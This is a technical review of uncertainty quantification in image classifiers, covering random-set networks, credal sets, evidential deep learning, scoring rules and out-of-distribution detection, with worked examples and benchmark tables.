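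A Bayesian can reply that the testimony enters through the likelihood. The testimony is equally probable whether Peter or John is guilty, so it does not change their relative odds. A Bayesian is also not limited to a single distribution over outcomes, since the posterior over a coin's bias shows how much evidence supports the prediction. The position paper concedes that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place priors over priors, can model epistemic uncertainty and may solve some of these problems, but it still objects that they require too much computation.

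Defenders of belief functions can still answer that a flat prior over the coin's bias implies a probability of exactly 10% that the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time in the long run, and no toss has yet supported that figure. Bayesians usually respond that anyone who has to act must weigh the possibilities somehow. The pignistic formula also does this, and its equal division is no better supported by evidence than a flat prior.

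Manchingal and colleagues also argue that priors are arbitrary and can bias learning for a long time. For example, someone might start with a prior for a fair coin equivalent to having seen 90 heads and 10 tails. After 10 tosses with 5 heads, the predicted probability of heads is still 0.86. If half the tosses are heads, it falls to 0.54 after 1,000 tosses and 0.504 after 10,000. The position paper cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem in support, but that theorem gives conditions under which the prior's influence vanishes as data accumulate, so it supports the Bayesian side at least as much.

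Those conditions generally fail for a network with more weights than training examples. Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior over some weights stayed equal to the prior because no training image contained information about them. The premise is therefore stronger for neural networks than for coins.

One of the position paper's supporting claims, that Jeffreys' prior depends on how the unknown quantity is parameterised, is mistaken. Harold Jeffreys designed the prior to avoid this dependence. Flat priors do have this flaw. If θ is a coin's probability of heads, a flat prior on θ gives a probability of 0.5 that θ² is below 0.25, while a flat prior on θ² gives 0.25.

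Using a set of priors, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does, shows how much the answer depends on the prior, but someone still has to choose the set. The random-set paper lists not needing a prior as an advantage of belief functions. But a network that outputs belief functions still has an architecture, random starting weights and a training procedure, which determine its output for a wolf much as a prior would.

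The third premise, that Bayesian averaging hides disagreement, holds only if a system outputs just the average. The pignistic probability loses the same kind of information, so the objection also applies to any second-order method that relies on it.

The position paper argues for generalising Bayesian methods rather than abandoning them. Belief functions include ordinary probabilities as a special case, so they can express everything that a single distribution can. But greater expressive power does not guarantee that a network will learn the right masses.

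### How a random-set network works

A random-set neural network outputs a degree of belief for sets of classes as well as for single classes. With N classes there are 2ᴺ sets, which is 1,024 for ten classes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Manchingal and colleagues therefore choose a limited number of sets before training.

The method for choosing sets of classes starts with a trained standard network and collects its internal features for the training images. It compresses these features to three dimensions and fits an ellipsoid to each class, covering 95% of the class's images. If the ellipsoids for deer and fox overlap heavily, {deer, fox} is a useful set to include, because the features do not separate the two animals well. The method scores each set by the volume its ellipsoids share divided by the total volume they cover, and keeps the K sets with the highest scores. K was 20 for data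 sets with about ten classes, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet. Choosing the sets took two minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet.

The network has one output for each single class and one for each chosen set. Each training label becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every set that contains the true class. If the only chosen set is {deer, fox}, the targets for a photograph of a fox are:

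| {deer} | {fox} | {badger} | {deer, fox} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last layer uses a separate sigmoid function for each output, which squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1, so the outputs need not add up to one. The loss is binary cross-entropy, averaged over the sets, plus two small penalties:

L = −(1/n) · Σ [t log b + (1 − t) log(1 − b)] + αMᵣ + βMₛ

Here n is the number of outputs, b is the network's belief in a set and t is the target. Mᵣ grows when the beliefs imply negative masses, and Mₛ grows when the masses add up to more than one. The weights α and β both worked best at 0.001.

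The masses come from the beliefs by subtraction, a procedure called Möbius inversion. For a pair of classes, it is

m({deer, fox}) = Bel({deer, fox}) − Bel({deer}) − Bel({fox})

Suppose the outputs for a photograph are 0.5 for deer, 0.1 for fox, 0 for badger and 0.55 for {deer, fox}. The mass on the pair is then 0.55 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.05, but masses cannot be negative. When the penalties fail to prevent such results, Manchingal and colleagues set negative masses to zero and assign whatever is left to the whole list. Here that gives 0.5 to deer, 0.1 to fox and 0.4 to the whole list, the same masses as in the first example. This uncommitted mass is only a remainder, and the labels gave the network no target for its size.

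The network assigns the photograph to the class with the highest pignistic probability. The credal width of this prediction is the class's upper probability minus its lower probability, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The network has no output for the empty set, so it cannot represent "none of these".

### Accuracy and detection

Manchingal and colleagues compared their network with a standard network, a deep ensemble of five networks, Osband and colleagues' epinet, and two Bayesian methods: a Laplace approximation and function-space variational inference, which approximates a posterior over functions instead of weights. All of them used the same 50-layer architecture.

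The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and four AUROC values. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers in one test and photographs of landscapes and buildings in another. Networks trained on handwritten digits had to detect pictures of clothing, and networks trained on ImageNet had to detect images from ImageNet-O. The creators of ImageNet-O chose images from outside ImageNet's usual thousand classes that a trained network had confidently misclassified.

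| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Landscapes and buildings | Clothing | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5% | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.939 | 0.604 |
| Laplace approximation | 90.0% | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.897 | 0.411 |
| Function-space inference | 80.3% | 0.806 | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.506 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.7% | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.554 |
| Epinet | 91.6% | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.547 |
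| Standard network | 92.1% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.543 |

The random-set network scored best in every column. Its lead over the standard network was large for landscapes and clothing but only 0.018 for house numbers. All six detectors did poorly on ImageNet-O, though the random-set network did best. Its calibration error was practically the same as the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-10 (0.0484 compared with 0.0482) but clearly lower on ImageNet (0.142 compared with 0.194).

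The detection score for the random-set network was the entropy of its pignistic distribution, a single distribution that no longer shows uncommitted mass separately. These results therefore do not show that uncommitted belief detects unfamiliar images. Training on sets of classes may simply produce better single distributions, which would also explain the higher accuracy. Networks with a small budget of sets often did better than networks that used every possible set, although the full collection can express more.

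Credal width does depend on the uncommitted mass. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.007 for familiar images, 0.260 for house numbers and 0.587 for landscapes and buildings. The test closest to the wolf example used CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 images but belong to other classes. Their average width was only 0.072, although the AUROC was still 0.880. On ImageNet, the width was only slightly higher for ImageNet-O (0.272) than for familiar images (0.238).

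The conditions of the comparison may also have affected the ranking. Manchingal and colleagues trained every model from scratch for 200 epochs, except on ImageNet, without tuning each one separately, which they considered fairer. But methods need different settings. They suggest that function-space inference did unexpectedly badly because its inventors had optimised it for a smaller network and used heavier data augmentation. When the random-set and standard networks both started from pre-trained weights, their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 94.42% and 94.38%. With a vision transformer, the standard network was slightly better.

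The reported speeds should be read with similar care. One prediction took 1.91 milliseconds with either a random-set or a standard network, 7.11 milliseconds with the Laplace approximation and 13,163 milliseconds with the deep ensemble. The ensemble's five networks should take about five times as long as one, or about 10 milliseconds, so most of its time must come from how the test was set up. The training times are more plausible, at 113 minutes for the random-set network, 85 for the standard network and 427 for the ensemble.

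### An attack that left the images unchanged

Manchingal and colleagues also tested the network against deliberate manipulation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel of an image x slightly in whichever direction increases the loss J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

In two examples using attacked digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the standard network misclassified the digits with 99.01% and 96.74% confidence. The random-set network's confidence was 32.59% and 48.25%.

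On the full MNIST test set, the random-set network kept 89.7% accuracy under the strongest attack (ε = 0.05), while the standard network fell to 32.4% and the Laplace approximation to 34.3%. Under weak attacks, the Laplace approximation was the most accurate, with 98.6% at ε = 0.01 compared with 95.8% for the random-set network.

According to the paper, most of this apparent robustness arises because the random-set network is so confident and correct on many images that its loss, and therefore the gradient, is zero. The formula then leaves the image unchanged, however large ε is. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell from 93.5% to 63.4% under the weakest attack but only to 60.4% under one ten times as strong. A stronger attack that repeats the gradient step ten times fails for the same reason.

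Security researchers call this gradient masking. It makes an image harder to attack with one technique, but a small change that fools the network may still exist. An attacker could look for one by trying changes without using the gradient, or by designing them on a different network. The paper's results for both attacks therefore give little information about how robust the network is.

### Interval networks, credal ensembles and the credal wrapper

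The position paper counts three other designs as epistemic AI. One is the credal-set interval network, introduced in *CreINNs* (2024). It builds on interval neural networks, which calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2, an input of 2 contributes between 1.6 and 2.4 to the next layer. Carrying these ranges through the network produces a lower and an upper probability for each class.

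Each network in a credal deep ensemble outputs a range of probabilities for every class. Their loss draws on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well under unfavourable variations of the training distribution. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that credal ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than standard ensembles and perform about as well on familiar ones.

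The credal wrapper needs no new training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member of an existing ensemble gives each class. For the five networks that disagreed about the wolf, the ranges are 0.05 to 0.90 for deer, 0.08 to 0.90 for fox and 0.02 to 0.68 for badger. To get a single distribution, the wrapper starts from the lower limits and moves every class the same fraction of the way up its range, until the probabilities add up to one:

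β = (1 − Σ lower) / Σ (upper − lower) = 0.85 / 2.33 ≈ 0.365

This gives deer 0.36, fox 0.38 and badger 0.26, compared with 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18 for the plain average. One network's preference for badger has more influence here because the wrapper uses only the lowest and highest probabilities for each class. But the five networks that shared an error all give deer a probability between 0.96 and 0.99, so the wrapper cannot reveal their error.

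Manchingal and colleagues compared these three designs and the random-set network with other methods on CIFAR-10. They used the same Bayesian methods, deep ensemble and epinet as in the random-set paper, so the favourable result is not an independent confirmation.

### Choosing the width of a credal set

Taking the extremes of an ensemble has no clear statistical meaning, and a larger ensemble usually produces wider ranges. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have not agreed on how to build credal sets. They use relative likelihood, keeping every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction α of the best model's.

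For example, suppose 5 of 10 coin tosses are heads. The best single value of θ is 0.5, and with α = 0.15, every value from 0.22 to 0.78 remains plausible. If 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the plausible values range only from 0.47 to 0.53. This construction needs no prior, but someone must choose α.

Searching for all the plausible versions of a large network would take too long, so Hofman and colleagues adjust only its final scores. They add a constant to the score for one class and find how far they can raise and lower it before the likelihood of the training labels falls below the fraction α. These two limits give the upper and lower probability of that class for any new photograph. The method needs no retraining, and they report that it is competitive at detecting unfamiliar inputs with methods that take far more computation.

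However, the constants are the same for every photograph. If the rangers' network gives a wolf scores of 6 for deer, 2 for fox and 1 for badger, and the deer score may change by up to 1 in either direction, the probability of deer lies between 0.936 and 0.991. A real deer with the same scores gets the same range. The method can therefore show how firmly the training data support a given set of scores, but it cannot distinguish between two animals that the network gives the same scores.

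Credal sets also need measures of quality. Hofman and colleagues use coverage, which is how often the set contains the true distribution, and efficiency, which is one minus the average width of the probability ranges. A model that always outputs "0 to 1" for every class has perfect coverage and zero efficiency. Coverage is hard to measure because an ordinary label gives only one outcome, not the distribution it came from.

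### Sets and distributions built from the same predictions

In the comparisons so far, the second-order models differ from their rivals in training as well as in how they represent uncertainty, so the results don't isolate the effect of the representation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, removed the difference in training by building different representations from the same predictions. They took predictions from deep ensembles, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. From each group of predictions they built an equally weighted distribution over the members and a credal set bounded by the lowest and highest probability of each class. Any difference in performance then had to come from the representation or from the formula that turned it into a single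 uncertainty score.

They tried three formulas for each representation. For distributions, these were mutual information, a version of it based on variance, and Wasserstein distance, which finds the one central distribution closest to all the members and adds up their distances from it. For credal sets, one was the generalised Hartley measure, which multiplies the mass on each set by the logarithm of the set's size:

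GH = Σ m(A) log₂|A|

For the belief function with 0.4 on the whole list, this is 0.4 × log₂ 3, or about 0.63 bits. The other two were the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set, and maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes.

The table shows averages over the six kinds of model. In selective prediction, the model declines the images for which its confidence is lowest, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged as the share of declined images grows. The other columns give AUROC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers and clothing, and for networks trained on photographs of ships and tested on ships from other collections.

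| Representation and formula | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing | Other ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Distribution, variance | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Distribution, Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Credal set, generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| Credal set, entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
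| Credal set, maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.877 |

Neither representation was best overall. In statistical tests across the models, credal sets with the generalised Hartley measure ranked first at detecting unfamiliar images, and distributions with Wasserstein distance ranked first at selective prediction. The formula mattered more than the representation. On images of house numbers, replacing mutual information with Wasserstein distance raised the AUROC by 0.052 without a credal set, and the best credal score was only 0.013 higher than that. Comparing a credal method that uses a good formula with an ensemble that uses mutual information could therefore make the credal set seem responsible for an improvement that comes mostly from the formula.

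Wang and colleagues explain that the entropy difference did badly because it can give a narrow credal set the same score as total ignorance. With three classes (deer, fox and badger), any set that contains both an even split and certainty of a deer has the largest possible entropy difference. This includes a set that only runs between those two distributions, although it never favours fox or badger over deer. The generalised Hartley measure avoids this problem but requires a calculation over every subset of the classes, which is impractical when there are many classes.

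This study is a fairer test than the earlier ones, but it is not independent of them. Its lead author, Kaizheng Wang, and Fabio Cuzzolin also worked on the random-set network, and the E-pi project helped fund the study. The study leaves out random-set networks because there is no general way to build a random set from another model's predictions.

A comparison from outside the project supports the same conclusion. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for uncertainty methods and a benchmark run with it. Most of the team work at LMU Munich, where researchers also develop credal methods, so they have some stake in the outcome too. They ran the benchmark on ImageNet with a 50-layer network and averaged each result over three runs.

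A single standard network was hard to beat on selective prediction. The methods that did beat it included both credal sets and second-order distributions, so Hofman and colleagues suggest that how the underlying ensemble is built matters more for this task than how uncertainty is represented. The single network did clearly worse at detecting images very different from ImageNet's classes, such as close-ups of textures. The methods that outperformed it included an ordinary deep ensemble and CreRL, a credal method based on relative likelihood. Evidential networks, which learn from ordinary labels to output a second-order distribution in a single pass, consistently did worse than the single network on selective prediction and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

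## Whether a network can learn its own ignorance from labelled data

Evidential networks, which did poorly in that ImageNet benchmark, learn their uncertainty directly from the training labels. This is appealing because it takes only one network and one pass per photograph. But a training example contains only a photograph and a label such as "deer", not a measure of how uncertain the network should be about that photograph.

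Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that a network cannot learn a second-order distribution (a distribution over class probabilities) in the same way that it learns the probabilities themselves. It can learn probabilities from labels because similar photographs with different labels reveal frequencies. To learn a second-order distribution this way, it would need a sample of probabilities, which doesn't exist because each photograph has only one true set of class probabilities.

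### Evidence and the uncommitted share

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax layer with units that output a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class. With K classes, and with S as the total evidence plus K, the belief in class k and the uncommitted share are

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S

This is a belief function that puts mass only on single classes and on the whole list of classes. The evidence also defines a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, with parameters eₖ + 1. Its mean probability for class k is (eₖ + 1)/S, which is both Laplace's rule applied to eₖ imaginary sightings and the pignistic probability of the belief function.

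| Evidence for deer, fox, badger | S | Uncommitted share | Probability of deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.933 |
| 270, 0, 0 | 273 | 0.011 | 0.993 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities but very different uncommitted shares. The question is whether training produces the right amount of evidence. With pₖ as the probability of class k, and yₖ as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the main part of the loss is

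Σ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

For a photograph of a deer, the first term of the loss is 0.833 with no evidence, 0.011 with 27 units of evidence for deer and 0.0001 with 270. A second term penalises evidence for the wrong classes and is unaffected by evidence for the labelled class. Sensoy and colleagues raise the second term's weight gradually over the first ten passes through the data.

If every photograph of a certain kind is labelled "deer", the loss keeps falling as the evidence for deer grows, even if there is only one such photograph. If half of them are labelled "fox", the penalty keeps the evidence for both animals low. At the loss's minimum, the uncommitted share therefore depends on how ambiguous the labels are, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and not on how few there are.

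The original tests were nevertheless encouraging. Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. They trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes, including dogs and horses, and tested it on the other five, including cats and deer. On the unseen classes, their networks' predictions were much closer to an even spread than those of dropout, an ensemble or Bayesian networks. On the five familiar CIFAR-10 classes, their network was 83% accurate, compared with 76% for a standard network and 84% for dropout. To treat all the methods alike, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, so this comparison did not test the uncommitted share itself.

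### Proper scoring rules

The usual losses teach a network ordinary probabilities. Suppose 70% of the photographs with a certain kind of blur show deer and 30% show foxes. A ranger has to state one probability of deer for all of them and receives a penalty after each photograph. One possible penalty is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting the correct class as 1 and the other as 0. Another is the absolute error, which is one minus the probability stated for the correct class.

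| Stated probability of deer | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.30 |

The average Brier score and cross-entropy are lowest when the ranger forecasts 0.7, the true frequency. A loss that has this property for every true frequency is a strictly proper scoring rule. Absolute error is not proper, because the ranger minimises it by claiming certainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) gives a similar example for ordered classes, in which a loss that takes the order into account also favours complete certainty.

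*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits a proper score into two parts. One part remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and the other comes from imperfect knowledge. In the table, stating 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.50, of which 0.42 is unavoidable and 0.08 comes from being wrong about the frequency.

### Why labels cannot reward honest doubt

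Suppose the ranger does not know the frequency, and considers 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely. An honest second-order report would give each a probability of one half. Many evidential methods, including that of Sensoy and colleagues, score such a report by averaging the loss over the reported distribution. The ranger's beliefs imply a 70% chance of a deer, so the table applies, and the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.50. The ranger would get a better (lower) expected score, 0.42, by hiding the doubt and claiming to be certain that the frequency is 0.7.

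Bengs and colleagues prove that, for a class of losses that includes the Brier score and cross-entropy, a prediction that assigns all its probability to one distribution always achieves the lowest loss without a penalty on confidence, however small the sample. If a coin has landed heads once in two tosses, the best prediction is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.5, the same as after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

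Other methods average the reported probabilities first and then score the average. The honest report and the false claim of certainty then both score 0.42, so the score neither penalises nor rewards honesty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that many different Dirichlet distributions achieve the same lowest loss with this scoring. For example, parameters of 7 and 3 give the same average as 700 and 300, though the second pair implies a hundred times as much evidence.

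Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any other loss could work. If Q is the ranger's actual belief, R the report, and L(R, y) the loss when the label is y, the expected loss is

Σ q̄(y) · L(R, y)

where q̄(y) is the average probability of label y under Q. Only this average matters. A ranger who is sure of 0.7 and one who is torn between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore face the same expected loss for every possible report. The same reports are best for both, although honesty requires different ones, so no second-order loss based on labels can be strictly proper.

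Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem in the 2023 paper. It says that two broad kinds of loss cannot be proper even in the weaker sense, which requires only that no other report scores better than the honest one. They acknowledge that these two kinds do not cover every loss. The theorem also seems too strong for one of them. With two classes, the Brier score of the average prediction meets the stated conditions, yet no report scores better than the honest one. This exception does not make evidential learning work, because a loss that scores some dishonest reports as well as the honest one cannot train a network to report honestly.

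Proper scores are still useful once a second-order distribution exists. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows how to use them to measure the distribution's spread. For the ranger torn between 0.5 and 0.9, the Brier version of this measure is 0.08. It is zero only when all the belief is on a single distribution. The measure does not show whether 0.08 is the right amount of doubt.

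### Penalising confidence

Most evidential methods add a penalty to the loss for each training example, which grows as the output Q moves away from the flat distribution:

L(Q, y) = E_Q[ℓ(p, y)] + λ · KL(Q ‖ flat)

With cross-entropy as ℓ, the best output for an input is exactly a Dirichlet distribution with evidence eₖ = fₖ/λ, where fₖ is the share of the input's labels that belong to class k. The shares add up to one, so the total evidence is 1/λ regardless of the number of labels. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the total is ten units and the uncommitted share is 3/13, or 0.23. Setting λ to 0.01 lowers the uncommitted share to 0.03 with the same labels.

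Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that if λ is too small, complete certainty gives the lowest loss on any sample, and if λ is too large, some uncertainty remains however much data arrive. They leave open whether a value in between could avoid both problems. For cross-entropy, no value can, because in the exact formula the total evidence never depends on the number of labels.

Their simulation of coin tosses seems to contradict this. They divided the possible chances of heads into 1,000 bins and measured the entropy of the best second-order distribution, which could be at most 9.97 bits. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, as it should when a learner gains knowledge. But 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both gave 8.19 bits, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole sample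 instead of once per toss.

With cross-entropy and λ = 1, a single penalty for the whole sample gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. The loss used in variational inference has the same form, since it penalises the distribution of the weights once for the entire data set. The uncertainty then shrinks as data accumulate, but it also depends on a prior. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level seems to be necessarily Bayesian.

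### What evidential networks measure in practice

Jürgens and colleagues judge whether a network reports the right amount of uncertainty by comparing it with a reference distribution. To define this distribution, they imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source, training an ordinary network on each, and collecting the predictions for one input. The distribution depends on the architecture and the training method, so they do not present it as the only correct answer.

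Only a simulation allows unlimited new training sets. The simulated data had two classes and a single input, a number between 0 and 0.5. As the input increased across that range, the probability of one class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back. The experiment estimated the reference from 100 training sets and compared it with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

When the loss averaged over the reported distribution and had no penalty, the networks were almost completely certain at every sample size. Adding a penalty made them less certain, but their uncertainty still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference to this mismatch.

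Across 40 training runs of the same network on the same 1,000 examples, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely with the loss that scores the average prediction. With the other loss, they were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty reduced both problems, but according to Jürgens and colleagues the penalty works as an "uncertainty budget". Its weight λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, regardless of the true amount.

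These results concern the absolute size of the uncertainty. To detect a wolf, the network only has to assign it more uncertainty than it assigns a deer, and Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods often do well at detection. Shen and Wornell (2024) similarly argue, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which work despite poor estimates of uncertainty. They suggest that adding uncertainty about the model itself could improve both the detection and the estimates, but would take more computation.

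Good ranking is not guaranteed either. The loss is never computed on a photograph of a wolf, so the evidence the network assigns to such a photograph depends on how it extrapolates. Along a ray away from the data, each output of a ReLU network eventually changes linearly, so the evidence for a class can drop to zero or grow without limit. If it grows without limit, the uncommitted share approaches zero as the input moves further from the data.

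The reference distribution has a similar weakness. If every retrained network classifies the wolf as a deer, the reference is narrow too, and a method could match it perfectly without giving any warning.

### Training on outliers and counting by density

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, supply the missing target by training on extra images from outside the known classes and penalising any output on them other than the flat distribution. The engineer therefore decides how much doubt is right for these images. The method relies on future surprises resembling the chosen outliers. The rangers could use pictures of dogs, which might well raise the network's uncertainty about a wolf but would raise it less for a crane. Hein and colleagues' training on noise had the same limitation. It made their CIFAR-10 network much less confident on noise, but left its average confidence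 on CIFAR-100 photographs unchanged.

Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, are trained without outliers. They estimate the density of each class's training examples in the space of the network's internal features. The evidence for a class is the number of its training examples multiplied by its density at the new photograph. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 deer and the other classes contribute no evidence. A density of 0.02 gives 20 units of evidence and an uncommitted share of 3/23, or 0.13. A density of 0.0001 gives 0.1 units and a share of 0.97.

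A density has to integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, and evidence must fall towards zero somewhere away from the training data. This limit holds whatever the loss. However, posterior networks also train with an averaged cross-entropy and a penalty on confidence, so the objection by Bengs and colleagues still applies to the amount of evidence near the training data. The method also assumes that the features separate a wolf from a deer. If the network has learned only to recognise large grey-brown animals, it may map the wolf to the region where the density for deer is highest.

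### Several labels per photograph

Another option is to collect better labels. If ten rangers label a photograph and seven say "deer" while three say "fox", the training target is a distribution instead of a single class. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses such data to build credal sets with a guarantee. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to decide how large a set of answers must be.

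One method trains an ordinary network on part of the data and measures how far its predictions are from the label distributions in the rest. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If there are 99 held-out photographs and the rangers want 90% coverage, the method takes the 90th smallest distance, say 0.15. If the network then predicts 0.7 for deer, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for badger, the credal set contains every distribution within 0.15 of that prediction, and the probability of deer ranges from 0.55 to 0.85.

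The set contains the true label distribution at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is, though a poor network produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over photographs and does not hold for each one. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the held-out and new photographs does not depend on their order. This condition fails if a wolf arrives after the rangers collect their data.

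In this version, the distance is the same for every photograph, so a photograph of a wolf with the prediction above gets the same set as a photograph of a deer. A second version trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution and includes the label distributions that are likely enough under it, so the size of the set can vary. This second-order output has suitable training data because each target is itself a distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues lack repeated probabilities for any single photograph, so they pool many photographs.

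Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on sentence pairs that many people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other. Ten rangers provide only a rough estimate of the true distribution, and the researchers recognise that real labels will usually be noisy in this way. Collecting several labels for each photograph also takes more work, and disagreement among rangers over deer and foxes mainly shows which photographs are ambiguous.

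### Networks that fit almost as well

Credal sets based on relative likelihood can be built from ordinary labels alone. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) introduced CreRL, one of the methods that beat the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images in the ImageNet benchmark. Its threshold α is a minimum fraction of the best network's likelihood, as in Hofman and colleagues' score adjustment, but CreRL applies it to complete networks.

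Their example is a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten. The best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6, and the true value, 0.5, has a relative likelihood of 0.82. The set of values with relative likelihood of at least α therefore includes the true value when α is 0.8 but not when it is 0.9. Lowering α makes the set more likely to contain the true value but less informative.

Ordinary ensemble members tend to cluster near the best fit, so Löhr and colleagues train each one only until it reaches a chosen relative likelihood. With α = 0.2 and five networks, the targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where 1 is the best network. They also set one class's constant in the last layer of each new network to 100, so that one network initially gives deer a probability of essentially 1, another does the same for fox and another for badger. As a set, these initial predictions represent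 complete ignorance, and training brings them closer together.

The threshold is strict for a large data set because the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the labels. With 3,000 photographs, a relative likelihood of 0.2 allows the average cross-entropy to rise by only ln(5)/3,000, or about 0.0005, so all the networks in the set must fit the old photographs almost equally well. They may still disagree about a wolf, particularly if each began training with nearly all its probability on a different animal. But relying on this disagreement assumes that a few networks can represent the full range of plausible ones.

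### Methods that escape the objection

The results of Bengs and colleagues apply to any method that learns second-order uncertainty by comparing it with a single label. They don't apply to Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles or CreRL, which use labels only to fit ordinary probabilities. Bayesian neural networks get their uncertainty from a prior and Bayes' rule, deep ensembles from repeated training, and CreRL from a threshold on the likelihood. The results also don't apply to conformal credal sets, which compare predictions with label distributions. Someone still has to choose the prior, the number of networks, the threshold or the coverage, but no loss pushes these methods towards falsely reporting certainty.

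Evidential networks do not learn their own ignorance from labelled data, even when they rank inputs well by uncertainty. Prior networks represent their ignorance only where the engineer has supplied outliers, and posterior networks do so only to the extent that their density estimate limits the evidence.

The random-set network has the same problem in another form. The main part of its loss is lowest when the belief in "deer or fox" equals the probability of deer plus that of fox, which leaves no mass on the pair. Any uncommitted mass therefore means that the network has not fully minimised its loss. That mass may still be larger for unfamiliar photographs, as the credal widths on house numbers showed, but the network did not learn from the labels how large it should be.

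Ranges of probability are also hard to score. A ranger who believes only that the frequency of deer is between 0.5 and 0.9 has no single expected loss for each report, so a scoring method has to assume some rule for choosing between reports. One such rule is to choose the report whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. Under the Brier score, a ranger who follows this rule and has to report one number will report 0.5 for any range that includes 0.5, so the report does not show how wide the range was. Researchers are also still studying how to check the calibration of second-order classifiers, the subject of *Can we trust our models?* (2026).

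## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Evidential networks can rank inputs well by how unfamiliar they are, even when the amounts of evidence they output mean little. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed only to produce this ranking. Most use an ordinary trained network to compute one number for each input and flag the input if the number crosses a threshold, so they don't need a prior or several networks.

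### Unusual, unsure and wrong

An alarm from the camera might mean that the photograph is unlike the training set, that the network cannot decide between its classes, or that its label is wrong. These often occur together, but in any pair, one can occur without the other. For the table, we assume that the rangers have added "dog" to the class list because shepherds' dogs keep passing the camera.

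| Photograph | Output | Unlike the training set? | Network unsure? | Label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer in the first snow | Deer, 0.97 | Yes | No | No |
| Deer in an ordinary blurred night photograph | Deer, 0.51 | No | Yes | No |
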